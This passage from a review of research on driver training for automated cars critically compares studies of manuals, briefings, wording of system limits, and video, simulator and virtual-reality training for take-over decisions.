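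The recorded voice told participants in this experiment when to switch, so they did not have to decide whether the system could cope with the road ahead. The researchers did not analyse switches back to manual driving.

### Judging scenes in city traffic

In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) tested whether the kind of information found in an owner's manual helps drivers decide when to take over.

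The study's 28 participants sat in a driving simulator and watched projected videos of an automated car driving through a city. One group had received specific information about the system's capabilities and limits, and the other had received none. Participants pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever they thought that the car could not handle a situation and that they would have taken over on a real road.

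Before the experiment, the researchers classified each video as requiring a take-over or not, using the same descriptions of the system that the informed group received. That group had, in effect, been given the criteria for judging their answers, while the other participants had to rely on general ideas about what automated cars can do.

Overall, the information did not appear to help participants decide correctly. Boelhouwer and colleagues conclude that it changed participants' mental models too little or not at all, and that owner's manuals may not be enough for future systems. They suggest that the car itself may need to give drivers help suited to the person and the situation.

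One strength of the design is that some videos required a take-over and others did not, so participants could not do well just by pressing the button whenever they felt uneasy. But counting correct decisions can still miss a change in response bias. For example, if half the videos required a take-over and the information made participants press the button 20 percentage points more often in both kinds of video, the number of correct decisions would stay the same. Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) have published their materials and simulator data, which should make it possible to calculate sensitivity and bias for each group.

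The experiment's relevance to level 3 is less clear. Boelhouwer and colleagues describe the car as partially automated, which usually means level 2, yet later work cites their study as evidence about level 3. The dataset's title describes the car as "highly automated", which in older European usage often meant something close to level 3.

The task resembles level 2 more closely than level 3, since participants had to watch the road and notice for themselves when the car could no longer handle the situation. The city setting also differs from the motorways on which level 3 systems have worked so far. At level 3, the result is most relevant to a driver who happens to look up and has to decide whether to take over without a request from the car. It provides little evidence about how drivers respond to such requests.

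### Why the two results differ

Forster and colleagues found that a manual helped, while Boelhouwer and colleagues found that information about the system did not. The simplest explanation is that the first experiment measured whether people knew the conditions for switching the system on and could operate the controls, while the second measured whether they could judge a traffic scene. Both results could be right, which would mean that written information teaches people facts about the system and how to operate it, but not how to judge traffic scenes. The studies also differed in other ways, some of which could explain the disagreement.

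Both samples were small, so Boelhouwer and colleagues may have missed a real benefit. If their 28 participants were split evenly, a simple comparison of the two groups would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 1.1 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. For example, if the percentage of correct decisions typically varied by ten points between drivers, the information would have had to raise the average by about 11 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. A benefit of five points would have been missed about three times in four.

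A very large benefit is harder to reconcile with their result. In Forster's experiment, the manual raised agreement that level 3 was unavailable on some road sections by 2.5 points on the seven-point scale, or roughly 1.5 standard deviations, judging from the published intervals. An experiment with 14 people in each group would have detected an equally large improvement in decisions about traffic scenes more than nine times in ten. Effects that stand out in very small samples tend to be overestimates, so the true benefit of Forster's manual may well be smaller. Even so, sample size alone probably does not explain the disagreement, although their result leaves open the possibility that written information improves judgement a little.

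The comparison groups do not explain the difference in results either. Forster's comparison group had read at least a basic description of the two modes, whereas Boelhouwer's had received no information, which should have made it easier for Boelhouwer and colleagues to find a benefit. Their result would be less surprising if most scenes were so obvious that uninformed drivers already judged them well, as happened with Forster's question about whether the car displays when level 3 is available.

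Forster's results may also overstate how much an ordinary owner would learn from a manual. The participants worked for the company whose style the manual followed, so they may have been unusually good at reading it, and they answered the questions as soon as they had finished. This does not explain why Boelhouwer's informed participants did no better than people who had been told nothing.

The wording could matter more. A driver told that the system "may not work in poor visibility" has to decide what counts as poor, whereas a stated distance is at least definite. Forster's results on lane keeping suggest that presenting a limit as part of a task, instead of in a long passage of text, may also help. But we can't tell from the two experiments how much the wording contributed, because they also differed in almost everything else. To find out, researchers would have to show the same scenes to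 drivers who had read different versions of the information. Experiments on briefings have begun to compare such versions.

The most plausible explanation is that a limit described in a manual is hard to recognise on the road. Suppose a manual states that the system cannot drive through roadworks. The driver later sees a lorry with a flashing arrow 600 metres ahead in the next lane. To apply the limit, the driver has to remember it, notice the lorry, decide whether one vehicle counts as roadworks, and judge whether it will affect the car's own lane. A mistake at any step leads to the wrong decision, even though the driver would have answered a question about roadworks correctly.

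In Boelhouwer's experiment, participants had to find the evidence in a moving city scene and interpret it themselves. Forster's participants only had to know where to look, because the speedometer showed the speed and a symbol showed whether level 3 was available.

This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tests it directly. A better test would give the same drivers a questionnaire about the limits and then show them road scenes in which those limits did or did not apply. Teaching drivers what a limit looks like should help if they knew it but failed to recognise it. If they had forgotten it by the time they saw the scene, a reminder in the car might do more good than better examples. Some evidence already suggests that it is hard to explain in text when to use a system. *Is text-based user manual enough?* (Chen, Guo and Ebnali, 2023), a simulator study of level 3, found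 that people who had a written guide scored lower on strategic knowledge than those who had a video or an interactive guide.

Manufacturers could still make written limits easier to recognise. The level 3 car that Shivankar simulated could drive in fog if visibility was at least 50 metres. Few drivers can judge that distance by eye, but the marker posts beside German motorways normally stand 50 metres apart. A manual could tell drivers not to switch the system on if they cannot see from one post to the next. Manufacturers could test such instructions before applying for approval by giving ordinary drivers a draft manual and showing them scenes within and beyond the limit.

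## Which facts should a driver be told before the first drive?

Drivers can act on a limit of the automated system only if they remember it, and a level 3 system has many limits. A salesperson handing over the keys, or a screen shown before the first drive, may hold the driver's attention for a couple of minutes. The manufacturer has to choose what to cover in that time, and the driver may remember less of a longer list.

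Researchers working for SIP-adus, the Japanese government's research programme on automated driving, have tested this choice directly. They worried that people might switch on a level 3 system without knowing that it can ask them to take over. A SIP-adus web survey in the 2018 financial year supported their concern. About 70% of respondents understood what automation does at each level, but only about half understood take-over requests.

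### From one sentence to a full list

Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2021), in *How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?*, gave 100 drivers one of five briefings before they used a level 3 system in a simulator. None of the drivers had experience of automated driving. Each briefing contained everything in the shorter ones and added one item. Itoh, in *Effects of system information on drivers’ behavior in transition*, gives the wording in English:

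| Briefing | What it added |
|---|---|
| Automation only | "The system provides automated driving in expressways" |
| Possible take-over | "There are situations you need to takeover the control" |
| The request | "Please takeover the control when this message appears" |
| Typical situations | Examples, such as "when the vehicle approaches the target exit" |
| Every situation | An explanation of all the take-over situations the driver might meet |

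Ten drivers aged 50 or under and ten aged 60 or over received each briefing. They then completed 11 drives of two or three minutes, doing a visual search task on a screen while the car drove. When the driver had to take over, a message began to blink. The system switched off ten seconds later, and the drive ended five seconds after that. Drivers succeeded if they took over within the ten seconds.

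The first request came at a motorway junction, where the system had to stop driving. On the second drive, a vehicle in front hid a lane closure. Fog caused the request on the fourth drive, a lane closure in plain view on the fifth, and missing lane markings on the eighth. The hidden lane closure returned on the ninth, and on the tenth the system could no longer ensure safety. The car made no request on the third, sixth and seventh drives, so drivers could not expect one every time.

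Explaining typical situations raised the rate of successful take-overs from 55% to 95%. If these are shares of 20 drivers per group, 19 drivers succeeded with the explanation and 11 without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Explaining the take-over request cut the average response time at the first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds. These advantages shrank as drivers met more requests but did not disappear.

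Zhou and colleagues report that drivers given the full list did worse than those given examples, even when the cause of the take-over request was one that the shorter briefing had left out. Drivers given the full list may search it for a match before they reach for the wheel, or they may remember less of their briefing. But with 20 drivers in a group, a modest gap could also be luck. If 19 drivers had succeeded in one group and 16 in the other, for instance, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in three even with equally good briefings. It is safer to conclude that the extra situations did not help than that they did harm.

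The first test of the examples may also have been easy, because the briefing on typical situations mentioned the approach to an exit and the first request came at a junction. These drivers met almost exactly what they had just heard about. Age also seems to have mattered. In Itoh's graph of success over successive requests, the three most detailed briefings share one label for the younger drivers, while each briefing has its own label for the older drivers. This suggests that younger drivers needed little more than a description of the request, and that the examples mainly helped older drivers.

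Drivers succeeded in this experiment if they responded to a take-over request. The car determined when a take-over was necessary, so a driver who grabbed the wheel at every message and understood nothing else would have had a perfect score. The three drives without a request could have shown whether the fuller briefings also led to unnecessary take-overs, but the researchers measured how long drivers needed to start driving manually. The experiment therefore shows which facts help drivers respond to the car, but not which facts help them judge for themselves whether fog makes a take-over necessary.

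### Two of the briefings in a real car

In *Effects of explanation-based knowledge regarding system functions and driver's roles*, Zhou, Kamijo and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment on a test track with a level 3 car. They recruited 32 younger drivers (average age 37) and 24 older ones (average age 71). Half of each age group learned only that they might occasionally have to take over. The other half also learned what the take-over request looked and sounded like, and heard examples of situations that would cause one. All the drivers did a side task while the car drove.

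The younger drivers each faced ten take-over requests and the older drivers nine. At every one, more of the better-informed drivers took over successfully. SIP-adus published the number who avoided the obstacle in two of the events:

| Drivers and obstacle | Told only that they might have to take over | Also told about the request and typical situations |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, roadworks | 2 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
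| Younger, broken-down vehicle | 1 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Older, roadworks | 0 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Older, broken-down vehicle | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The roadworks results are hard to explain by chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the younger drivers and 0.01 for the older ones. The differences for the broken-down vehicle are in the same direction but are too small to be convincing in either age group alone.

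In the table, 11 of the 16 better-informed younger drivers failed to avoid the broken-down vehicle, although the car had asked them to take over. This doesn't contradict the 95% from the simulator, because avoiding an obstacle is harder than getting hold of the wheel in time. But it does show that a lot can still go wrong after a driver has heard the right facts.

The better-informed drivers in the track experiment received two extra facts, so its results can't show which one helped. A further SIP-adus simulator experiment separated the two facts. Drivers who knew what the take-over request looked like took over reliably faster than drivers who knew only that a take-over was possible, so knowing what the request looks like is useful even without examples.

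Three companies then ran their own trials of the same two briefings. At one company, 8 of 12 better-informed drivers avoided the obstacle, compared with 1 of 10 of the others. At another, which used a level 2 car, the figures were 6 of 9 and 1 of 9. The difference was smaller at the third company, with 5 of 14 against 2 of 13. None of its drivers had heard the car's spoken request beforehand, and SIP-adus concluded that drivers need to hear the sound itself. That may be right, but this company had also described the request to its less-informed group, so its two groups differed mainly in the examples, which may help drivers less than the description does.

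### How to word a limit

The same project tested how to phrase these facts, in two simulator experiments that Itoh describes. Both assumed a level 2 system.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some drivers that the system might malfunction while it was operating, and others that "you" might have to take over while it was operating. About half of each group also received an explanation of the take-over request. Each of the four combinations had 22 or 23 drivers, most of them young. The drivers had no side task. The system then failed and issued a take-over request, with no visible cause on the road.

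Drivers who had heard the sentence about themselves took hold of the wheel more than a second sooner than those who had heard the one about a malfunction. Both sentences describe the same event, but a driver who hears about a malfunction still has to work out what to do, and might expect the car to stop or repair itself.

SIP-adus found something similar with messages inside the car. When a simulated car dropped from level 3 to level 2, drivers responded appropriately in 49 of 60 cases if the message asked them to monitor their surroundings, compared with 39 of 60 if it announced a move to level 2.

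The second wording experiment was about how to describe the system's limits. A manufacturer can describe a limit by function, explaining what the system cannot do, or by scene, explaining where the driver will meet the problem. A functional description applies to more situations. A driver who knows that the system needs to see lane lines could, in principle, predict trouble in fog, in snow and where the paint is worn. The researchers expected younger drivers to make such inferences. They expected drivers who had learned a scene to cope with that scene but not with similar ones.

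*Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers* (Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki, 2020) reports a version with 96 drivers in four groups. Each driver learned three limits, in one of two forms, and then faced both the scenes covered in the briefing and related scenes that were not.

| Described by function | Described by scene | Related scenes left unexplained | Did the car give an alert? |
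|---|---|---|---|
| The system does not work when it cannot sense the lane lines | Dense fog | Faded markings, heavy snow | Yes |
| It cannot recognise static objects on the road | A lane closed because of objects on the road | A lane closed for roadworks, a stopped car | No |
| It cannot change lanes by itself | The approach to a junction | A lane that ends | Yes |

Drivers who had learned scenes intervened safely 95% of the time and took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 88% and 2.3 seconds for those who had learned functions. The difference is small, but it is contrary to what the researchers expected. Itoh's explanation is that ordinary drivers can't easily picture when "cannot see the lane" will apply. This fits the earlier finding by Boelhouwer and colleagues that information about a system did not help drivers judge city scenes.

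Half of the drivers were also told explicitly that the car might fail to alert them. This warning helped when combined with scenes, but drivers who received it with functional descriptions tended to rely too heavily on the automation, judging from their glances and interviews. This is odd, since one would expect such a warning to make people more careful. Perhaps a technical description makes the system sound more capable than it is.

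None of this wording solved the problem of silent failure. In the experiment on Itoh's slides, the system failed to detect a traffic cone in the driver's lane and made no request. Many drivers in every group failed to deal with the cone, young and old, whether they had learned functions or scenes. Telling some that a request might not come and others that they had a duty to monitor the road was not enough. The researchers had not told anyone which objects the system might miss, and Itoh concludes that drivers need as specific an explanation of this as possible.

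An average of 95% can hide this kind of failure. With nine events, the average could still be 95% if more than four in ten drivers failed at one event and everyone succeeded at the other eight. These drivers were also using level 2, where watching for cones is part of the driver's job.

### Teach the limits or the responsibility?

Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez, of the University of Toronto, question whether drivers should learn lists of system limits. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) argues that these lists are long, differ between manufacturers and can change with a software update, and that drivers forget limits they never encounter. It also argues that the driver's responsibility is quicker to teach and stays the same from car to car.

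In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared two training videos online. The study concerned level 2 driving with lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. One video listed situations in which the systems might not work. The other stressed that the driver remains responsible and used two example scenarios to show how to use the systems.

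The two videos did not differ in how well they taught drivers to tell situations the systems could handle from those they could not, but the video about limits shifted response bias. Drivers who had watched it were more inclined to answer that the systems would fail and that they would take over, and they trusted the systems less in scenes the systems could handle. The difference had disappeared at a follow-up at least four weeks later. By then only three participants had encountered any of the limits from their training, which supports the point about forgetting.

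*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) reports a later simulator study of 40 drivers. Thirteen watched a video on the automation's limits, 13 watched one on the driver's responsibility, and 14 received no training. Each video lasted about eight minutes. All the drivers used a system that tracked their eyes, showed a warning after they had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. They believed they could earn a bonus by doing well at both driving and a side task, which involved scrolling through phrases on a tablet.

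Each driver faced eight events in which their car had to slow down. In four, the automation could brake hard enough by itself, and in the other four the driver had to act to avoid a collision. Half of the eight events involved a vehicle changing lanes in front, which both videos had covered. The other half involved braking vehicles, which neither video had mentioned.

Before any sign of trouble appeared, the drivers trained on responsibility looked at the tablet for three seconds or longer 75% less often than the untrained drivers, and 65% less often than those trained on limits. The 65% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 87%. When the drivers trained on responsibility took over, they also did so earlier than either of the other groups. Training on limits had no detectable benefit over no training.

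There is good evidence that the responsibility video made drivers more attentive, but much weaker evidence that it improved their decisions. Training had no detectable effect on whether drivers took over, or on how close they came to the vehicle ahead. Across all groups, drivers took over in about 86% of events. The published odds imply that they did so in roughly 90% of events where it was necessary and 80% where it was not. The responsibility group took over earlier, but how much earlier did not depend reliably on whether the take-over was necessary. These drivers seem to have become quicker to act without becoming better at telling necessary take-overs from unnecessary ones.

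The comparison was also imperfect. DeGuzman acknowledges that the responsibility video had moving scenes and recordings of drivers, whereas the limits video used still pictures, so one may have been more engaging than the other. The responsibility video also described one limit, the lane change, and its advantages over no training were broader in lane-change events. DeGuzman suggests combining the two approaches when there is time.

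Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) tested such a combination for the AAA Foundation in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*. All 60 drivers in their first experiment watched a video on what three driver assistance systems do, how to operate them and when they may not work. Twenty watched only this video. Another 20 also learned about problems with drivers themselves, such as trusting the system too much and losing track of the road. The remaining 20 had their answers on a knowledge test corrected before they watched the basic video.

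Knowledge rose in all three groups, and it rose most in the group that received corrections. That group's score on adaptive cruise control, for instance, went from 62% to 91%. But the tests before and after training used the same questions, and these drivers had already seen the right answers, so some of their gain may come from remembering them.

The drivers then used the systems in a simulator, with instructions to switch a system off when they thought it had reached a limit. The three groups made the correct decision between 68% and 72% of the time, with no reliable difference between them. Accuracy varied far more with the scene than with the training. In heavy traffic, 98% of drivers decided correctly, but only 48% did so with faded lane lines and 43% in a dark tunnel, even though the training had covered lane-line visibility and poor lighting. Drivers also switched off systems unnecessarily,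 with 42% doing so on a moderate motorway bend that the level 2 system could handle.

Drivers who had learned about overtrust and inattention steered more steadily. Their position in the lane typically varied by about 36 centimetres, compared with 42 for the basic group and 45 for the group with corrections, although the difference from the basic group was borderline. Steadier steering is welcome, but it is weak evidence of whether they knew when to take over.

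The design may have hidden a benefit, because the automation kept working properly in every scene, including those beyond its stated limits. A few participants explained afterwards that they had left it on because nothing had gone wrong. The researchers counted this as an error, though many drivers would do the same on the road. Since everyone had some training, the experiment also can't show whether the basic lesson on limits improved decisions compared with no lesson.

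These studies do more to weaken the case for giving drivers long lists of limits than to support emphasizing their responsibility. DeGuzman cites other research in which drivers who understood the limits of adaptive cruise control took over faster when they met one, so knowing the limits can help. But it is difficult to get drivers to apply this knowledge when deciding whether to take over, and reminding them that they are responsible doesn't teach them when fog is too dense for the system.

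### What carries over to a driver who need not watch

A level 3 driver who took the Toronto lesson on responsibility literally would keep supervising the car. Fewer glances at a tablet counted as an improvement in that study, but at level 3 drivers are allowed to look at it.

Training that makes people act sooner in every situation also makes more sense at level 2 than at level 3, because a level 2 driver who takes over unnecessarily is already watching the traffic. In its plan for the 2017 financial year, the Japanese programme SIP-adus set a separate question for each level: for level 2, the hazards that the system might overlook, and for level 3, the minimum that drivers must know about take-over requests.

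The advice to describe the driver's job instead of the machine's does seem to carry over to level 3. The sentence with "you" in it worked better at level 2, and nothing about it depends on watching the road. The preference for scenes over functions should also carry over, at least for take-over requests, because a level 3 driver who looks up from a film has even less time to work out what "cannot sense the lane lines" means. Describing a scene would help less with the undetected cone, because a driver who has not looked up cannot recognise the scene.

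A level 3 version of the responsibility lesson would have to cover what drivers may do as well as what they must do. DeGuzman points out that cars with level 3 will often have level 2 as well. Because drivers may look away in level 3 but not in level 2, a single slogan about responsibility won't cover both modes, and a mistake about which one is on could be dangerous.

Some direct evidence suggests that a general lesson on automation and the driver's role helps at level 3, even when drivers are also briefed on the system they will use. A month before the experiment in Itoh (2020), *User Education and Training*, some drivers took a course on the levels of automation, how level 3 works, when it hands over control and the driver's role. All drivers then received an explanation of their system, followed by trials. With one level 3 system, drivers who had taken the course crashed into a stopped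 vehicle at a rate of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for those who had not. With another, the rates were 0.11 and 0.25. Itoh gives no group sizes, so it is hard to know how reliable these rates are, and the course covered too many topics to show which of them mattered.

For the car in the fog, a briefing on these lines might run:

> You can read or watch a film while the car is driving, but stay awake and in your seat because you may have to take over. When you see this picture of hands on a wheel and hear this chime, take the wheel straight away, even if the road looks clear. Expect this signal before your exit, at roadworks and in thick fog. In the other mode, which shows this symbol, you must watch the road all the time. If you can't see from one marker post to the next, don't switch the system on.

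The Japanese experiments provide fairly good support for the sentences about taking over and about the request, and for the short list of examples. But the last sentence requires the driver to judge the conditions before the car has made any request, and none of those experiments measured that decision.

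## Do video and simulator training teach more than text?

In most experiments, drivers who trained with videos or simulators did better than drivers who only read. A written briefing can tell drivers to expect a take-over request in thick fog. A video can show them what that fog looks like from the driver's seat, and a simulator can also let them practise taking the wheel. The advantage over text is clearest for what drivers know and how quickly they respond to their first take-over request. It is much less certain for the decision whether to take over at all.

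There is fairly little research on training drivers for automated cars. In *Challenges for automated vehicle driver training*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues found only 26 relevant papers in a literature search in October 2019, and some of those concerned level 1.

### What drivers know after training

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people with little or no experience of driving automation to learn about a level 3 system from a written guide, a video or an interactive guide. The video included "use cases", or worked examples of situations a driver might meet, and the interactive guide let people practise those situations. Everyone then took a written test and made two trips in a driving simulator.

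The groups did not differ reliably in declarative knowledge (facts about the system). The video group did better than the written group on procedural knowledge (how to operate the system) and strategic knowledge (when to use it or take over). The interactive group did better than the written group only on strategic knowledge.

Text did best on facts, which makes sense because a sentence can convey that fog is a limit as well as a film can. The people who had practised had no reliable advantage in procedural knowledge, which is more surprising. Some of them may have been able to operate the car without being able to describe how in writing.

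Each group also had only about ten people. An experiment that small would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five, so the guides may well have differed in how well they taught facts. The advantages that did show up are probably overestimated.

*Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi, 2020) also studied a level 3 system, with larger groups. The 84 participants came from three colleges and had an average age of 24. Twenty-one received no training, and the others took a tour of about an hour that covered the car's sensors and limits, the danger of trusting it too much, and seven examples of passing control between car and driver.

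One group of 21 followed the tour as text and video on a monitor. The other two groups wore a virtual reality headset, in which they could walk around the car and practise the seven examples. One of these groups used a gamepad and the other a steering wheel and pedals.

The table gives each group's average score on a 15-question test and how long its members took to resume control at their first urgent request, when a car was blocking the lane.

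| | No tour | Video | Headset and gamepad | Headset, wheel and pedals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | 31.7% | 46.1% | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| Average take-over time | 4.63 s | 3.72 s | 2.94 s | 2.83 s |
| Standard deviation of take-over time | 2.23 s | 1.35 s | 0.53 s | 0.95 s |

After an hour of text and video, people still got more than half the questions wrong. The headset groups scored 17 to 20 percentage points higher, although all three tours covered the same material. The headset may have held their attention better, or practising may have helped them remember more. The steering wheel made no detectable difference to what people knew.

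### The first take-over

In the test drives, Ebnali and colleagues had participants watch a nature documentary on a tablet while the simulated car drove. Each of three blocks included two take-over requests, one for a blocked lane and one for a motorway exit. Each request gave the driver ten seconds.

At the first blocked lane, the headset groups resumed control about 1.7 seconds sooner than the untrained group. Their times also varied less, which may matter more, because the slowest drivers risk running out of time. An untrained driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed about 9.1 seconds, nearly the whole time budget. The same calculation gives 6.4 seconds after the video and 4.7 seconds after practice with a wheel and pedals.

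Whether the video helped is less clear. Ebnali and colleagues report that the video group was reliably faster than the untrained group, but a simple comparison using their averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.12. Their statistics also imply that they analysed only 72 drivers for this take-over request, although they report missing data for just three.

Drivers who had practised with a wheel and pedals also steered more steadily than the other three groups over the next mile. The gamepad group had practised the same examples in the same headset, so the controls most likely explain the difference. Practising with a gamepad seems to have taught people to respond quickly but not to steer smoothly, which is a physical skill.

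These advantages did not last long. By the second blocked lane, the groups no longer differed reliably in take-over time, and the difference in steering disappeared after that event. After one or two requests, the untrained drivers had learned much of what the others had learned in an hour. A clumsy first take-over does no harm in a simulator, but on a motorway the first urgent request could come in fog at 95 km/h, so an advantage that lasts for only one request may still be worth having.

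Headset training also made some people dizzy or disoriented. In the group that used a wheel and pedals, 38% reported moderate or severe dizziness and 43% reported disorientation, compared with 23% and 19% in the gamepad group. A dealer who offered this training would have to give some customers time to recover before they drove home.

Practice also helped in the study by Chen and colleagues. After an unscheduled take-over request, the interactive group had the shortest manual response times and controlled the car better. The groups did not differ reliably in their visual response times, so practice seems to have shortened the time between looking up and acting, and probably did not help people notice the request. Those who had practised may have understood the scene sooner, or simply known how to take back control.

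The interactive group also looked at the road more while the automation was less reliable, although level 3 does not require this.

Rodak, Pełka and Kruszewski (2024), in *Automated Driving Systems*, tested 81 Polish drivers with an average age of 42 and little or no experience of driver assistance. Twenty-seven practised in a simulator, 27 took an e-learning course with semi-interactive video, and 27 read a one-page manual. The researchers call the system level 4, but it issued take-over requests before two crash scenes and hit the obstacle if the driver did nothing, so these drivers had at least as much responsibility as at level 3.

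Drivers who had practised responded to take-over requests faster than those who had read the manual. At first, they also needed less time and fewer attempts to switch the system on, but by the third occasion the two groups did not differ reliably. Across all drivers, the average response time fell from 3.8 seconds at the first request to 2.7 seconds at the third.

One experiment tried to compare video and text directly, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. In *Assessing Training Methods for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Autonomous Vehicle Functions*, Murtaza, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 48 students and staff at RMIT University in Melbourne. Everyone first watched a video that explained two functions, lane keeping and an "Autopilot" that simulated full automation. They then had 15 minutes with a four-page manual, and were meant to focus on collision avoidance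 and adaptive cruise control. During a simulated drive, a recorded voice told them to switch on each function.

| Function | Format | Pressed the correct button | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Video | 100% | 3.16 s |
| Lane keeping | Video | 77% | 4.04 s |
| Collision avoidance | Manual | 79% | 4.22 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | Manual | 68% | 5.32 s |

Murtaza and colleagues compared Autopilot with collision avoidance, because both buttons were on the steering wheel, and lane keeping with adaptive cruise control, because both were on a panel beside the driver. In each pair, participants were more accurate on the function taught by video. But the researchers did not teach any function by video to some participants and by manual to others, so the video functions may just have been easier to remember. Accuracy on the two video functions differed by 23 percentage points,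 more than the difference between video and manual in either pair. The manual also described all four functions, so participants may have studied the video ones twice.

Even a cleaner version of this test would show only whether people can find a button when a voice names the function, not whether they know when the system will fail.

### Deciding whether to take over

Ebnali Harari, Hulme and colleagues (2019), in *How does training effect users’ attitudes and skills*, measured drivers' decisions as well as their control in level 3 driving. Of the 54 participants, 18 trained in a simulator, 18 trained by video and 18 received no training. The researchers assessed everyone's driving before and after the training.

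Video and simulator training both shortened take-over times and made drivers steadier in speed and lane position. Drivers' trust in the system was also less erratic after either kind of training. Only simulator training made drivers better at deciding whether a take-over was necessary. Neither kind meaningfully changed the number of crashes, average speed or how acceptable people found the automation.

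The researchers measured "take-over decision accuracy", meaning whether drivers correctly decided that a take-over was or was not necessary. Drivers who took over every time would therefore not get a perfect score. But like any single accuracy score, it can't distinguish better judgement from a change in response bias. If most of the situations required a take-over, drivers could raise their scores just by taking over more often.

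Because everyone was assessed before training, even the untrained group had driven the car once before the final assessment, and people learn a lot from their first few take-over requests. The benefits of training therefore go beyond the effect of a first encounter with automation.

The result for crashes is not very informative, because crashes are rare and each group had only 18 drivers. Even if four untrained drivers and only one trained driver had crashed, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three.

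No group read a text, so this experiment can't show whether either kind of training is better than a manual. The Polish study allows that comparison. In one part of the drive, Rodak and colleagues reduced visibility with fog, and the system made no take-over request. All three forms of training had included the instruction to take control in severe weather.

| Training | Took over in fog |
|---|---|
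| Simulator practice | 9 of 27 |
| E-learning | 10 of 27 |
| One-page manual | 2 of 27 |

The manual group's poor result is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 against simulator practice and 0.02 against e-learning. Shortly before they encountered bad weather, these drivers had read a single page that told them to take over in such conditions, but only two did. The result is probably not due to a long or confusing manual.

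But most drivers in each of the other two groups also left the system on in fog, even after a course that covered that situation. The test had no comparison scene with thinner fog that the system could handle, so we can't tell whether the better groups learned to recognise dangerous fog or just became more willing to take over in any fog.

Drivers gave the three formats similar ratings when asked how far the training had met their expectations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the simulator averaged 5.8, e-learning 5.7 and the manual 5.6. These ratings would not have revealed the difference between the formats, so a carmaker that judged its training by customer satisfaction could easily keep the manual.

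### Deciding whether to switch the system on

A driver about to switch on a level 3 system is already watching the road, so a test that shows a road scene and asks for a decision is fairly realistic at that point. In *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) built an online course around this decision. They modelled it on the hazard perception test, a part of the British driving test in which learners watch clips of traffic and click when they see a hazard developing.

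The course was for a level 4 system designed for speeds between 50 and 70 mph, mainly on motorways. Drivers first read about its limits in five categories: road type, speed, bends, weather, and road condition. They also read about clues, such as road signs, that would help them anticipate these limits. Next, they watched 20 clips of real driving, each 20 to 50 seconds long. After each clip they rated how reliable the automation would be, decided whether it was safe and appropriate to switch it on, and explained their answers. They then learned the correct answer and which hazards they should have seen.

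The researchers matched 96 drivers in pairs by age, gender where possible, and how far they felt in control of what happens to them on the road. Both drivers in each pair read a nine-page manual, and one also took the course. Everyone took a test of 20 clips before training and another of 20 different clips afterwards, scoring one point for each correct decision about switching on the automation.

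| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| Manual and online course | 9.8 | 17.8 |

The course group improved by 8.0 points and the manual group by 2.8. The difference is very large, about 1.4 standard deviations, and the groups were big enough to make it convincing.

However, the right answer was "no" for 17 of the 20 clips in each test. A driver who answered "no" every time would have scored 17, almost as high as the course group's average. The course had the same imbalance, with only three clips in which it was appropriate to switch the automation on. So the scores alone can't show whether drivers had learned the automation's limits or had just learned to answer "no". Trust in automation also fell in both groups. Merriman and colleagues suggest this was because the training concentrated on unsafe conditions.

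The drivers' explanations are better evidence that they learned something specific. Before training, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group thought it was safe to switch the system on in a clip with poor lane markings, citing reasons such as clear roads and good weather. After training, 39 drivers in the course group and 24 in the manual group gave the poor markings as a reason not to switch it on. General caution would not lead anyone to mention lane markings. However, the researchers did not analyse the explanations in depth, and they report these counts only for poor markings, not for other hazards.

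A fairer test would include equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable scenes, so that someone who refused every time would score only 50%. It would also show whether the course discourages people from using the system in conditions it can handle.

### Pictures, examples, feedback or practice?

Video and simulator training often includes worked situations, feedback or a chance to practise. If drivers learn more from it than from text, these features may be the reason, rather than the moving pictures, and a manual could include some of them too. The experiments seldom varied the format or any one of these features on its own.

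| Groups compared | What differed besides the format |
|---|---|
| Written guide and video guide (30 drivers in the study) | The video included worked situations |
| Video tour and headset tours (84 drivers) | The headset groups practised and could walk around the car |
| Video and simulator training (54 drivers) | The simulator group could practise |
| Manual, and manual with online course (96 drivers) | The course added text, clips and feedback, and rehearsed the test questions |
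| Video and manual (48 drivers) | Each format taught different functions |
| Manual, e-learning and simulator (81 drivers) | The manual was a single page, and the others offered practice |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of moving pictures. Chen and colleagues attribute their video's advantage partly to its use cases. Words can also describe situations, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In the Japanese experiment on level 2, drivers who heard about dense fog or a closed lane intervened safely slightly more often than those who heard which functions would fail. A written guide with good examples might therefore match a video on strategic knowledge, at much less cost. But a video is probably better than text at showing how faint lane markings have to be before they cause trouble.

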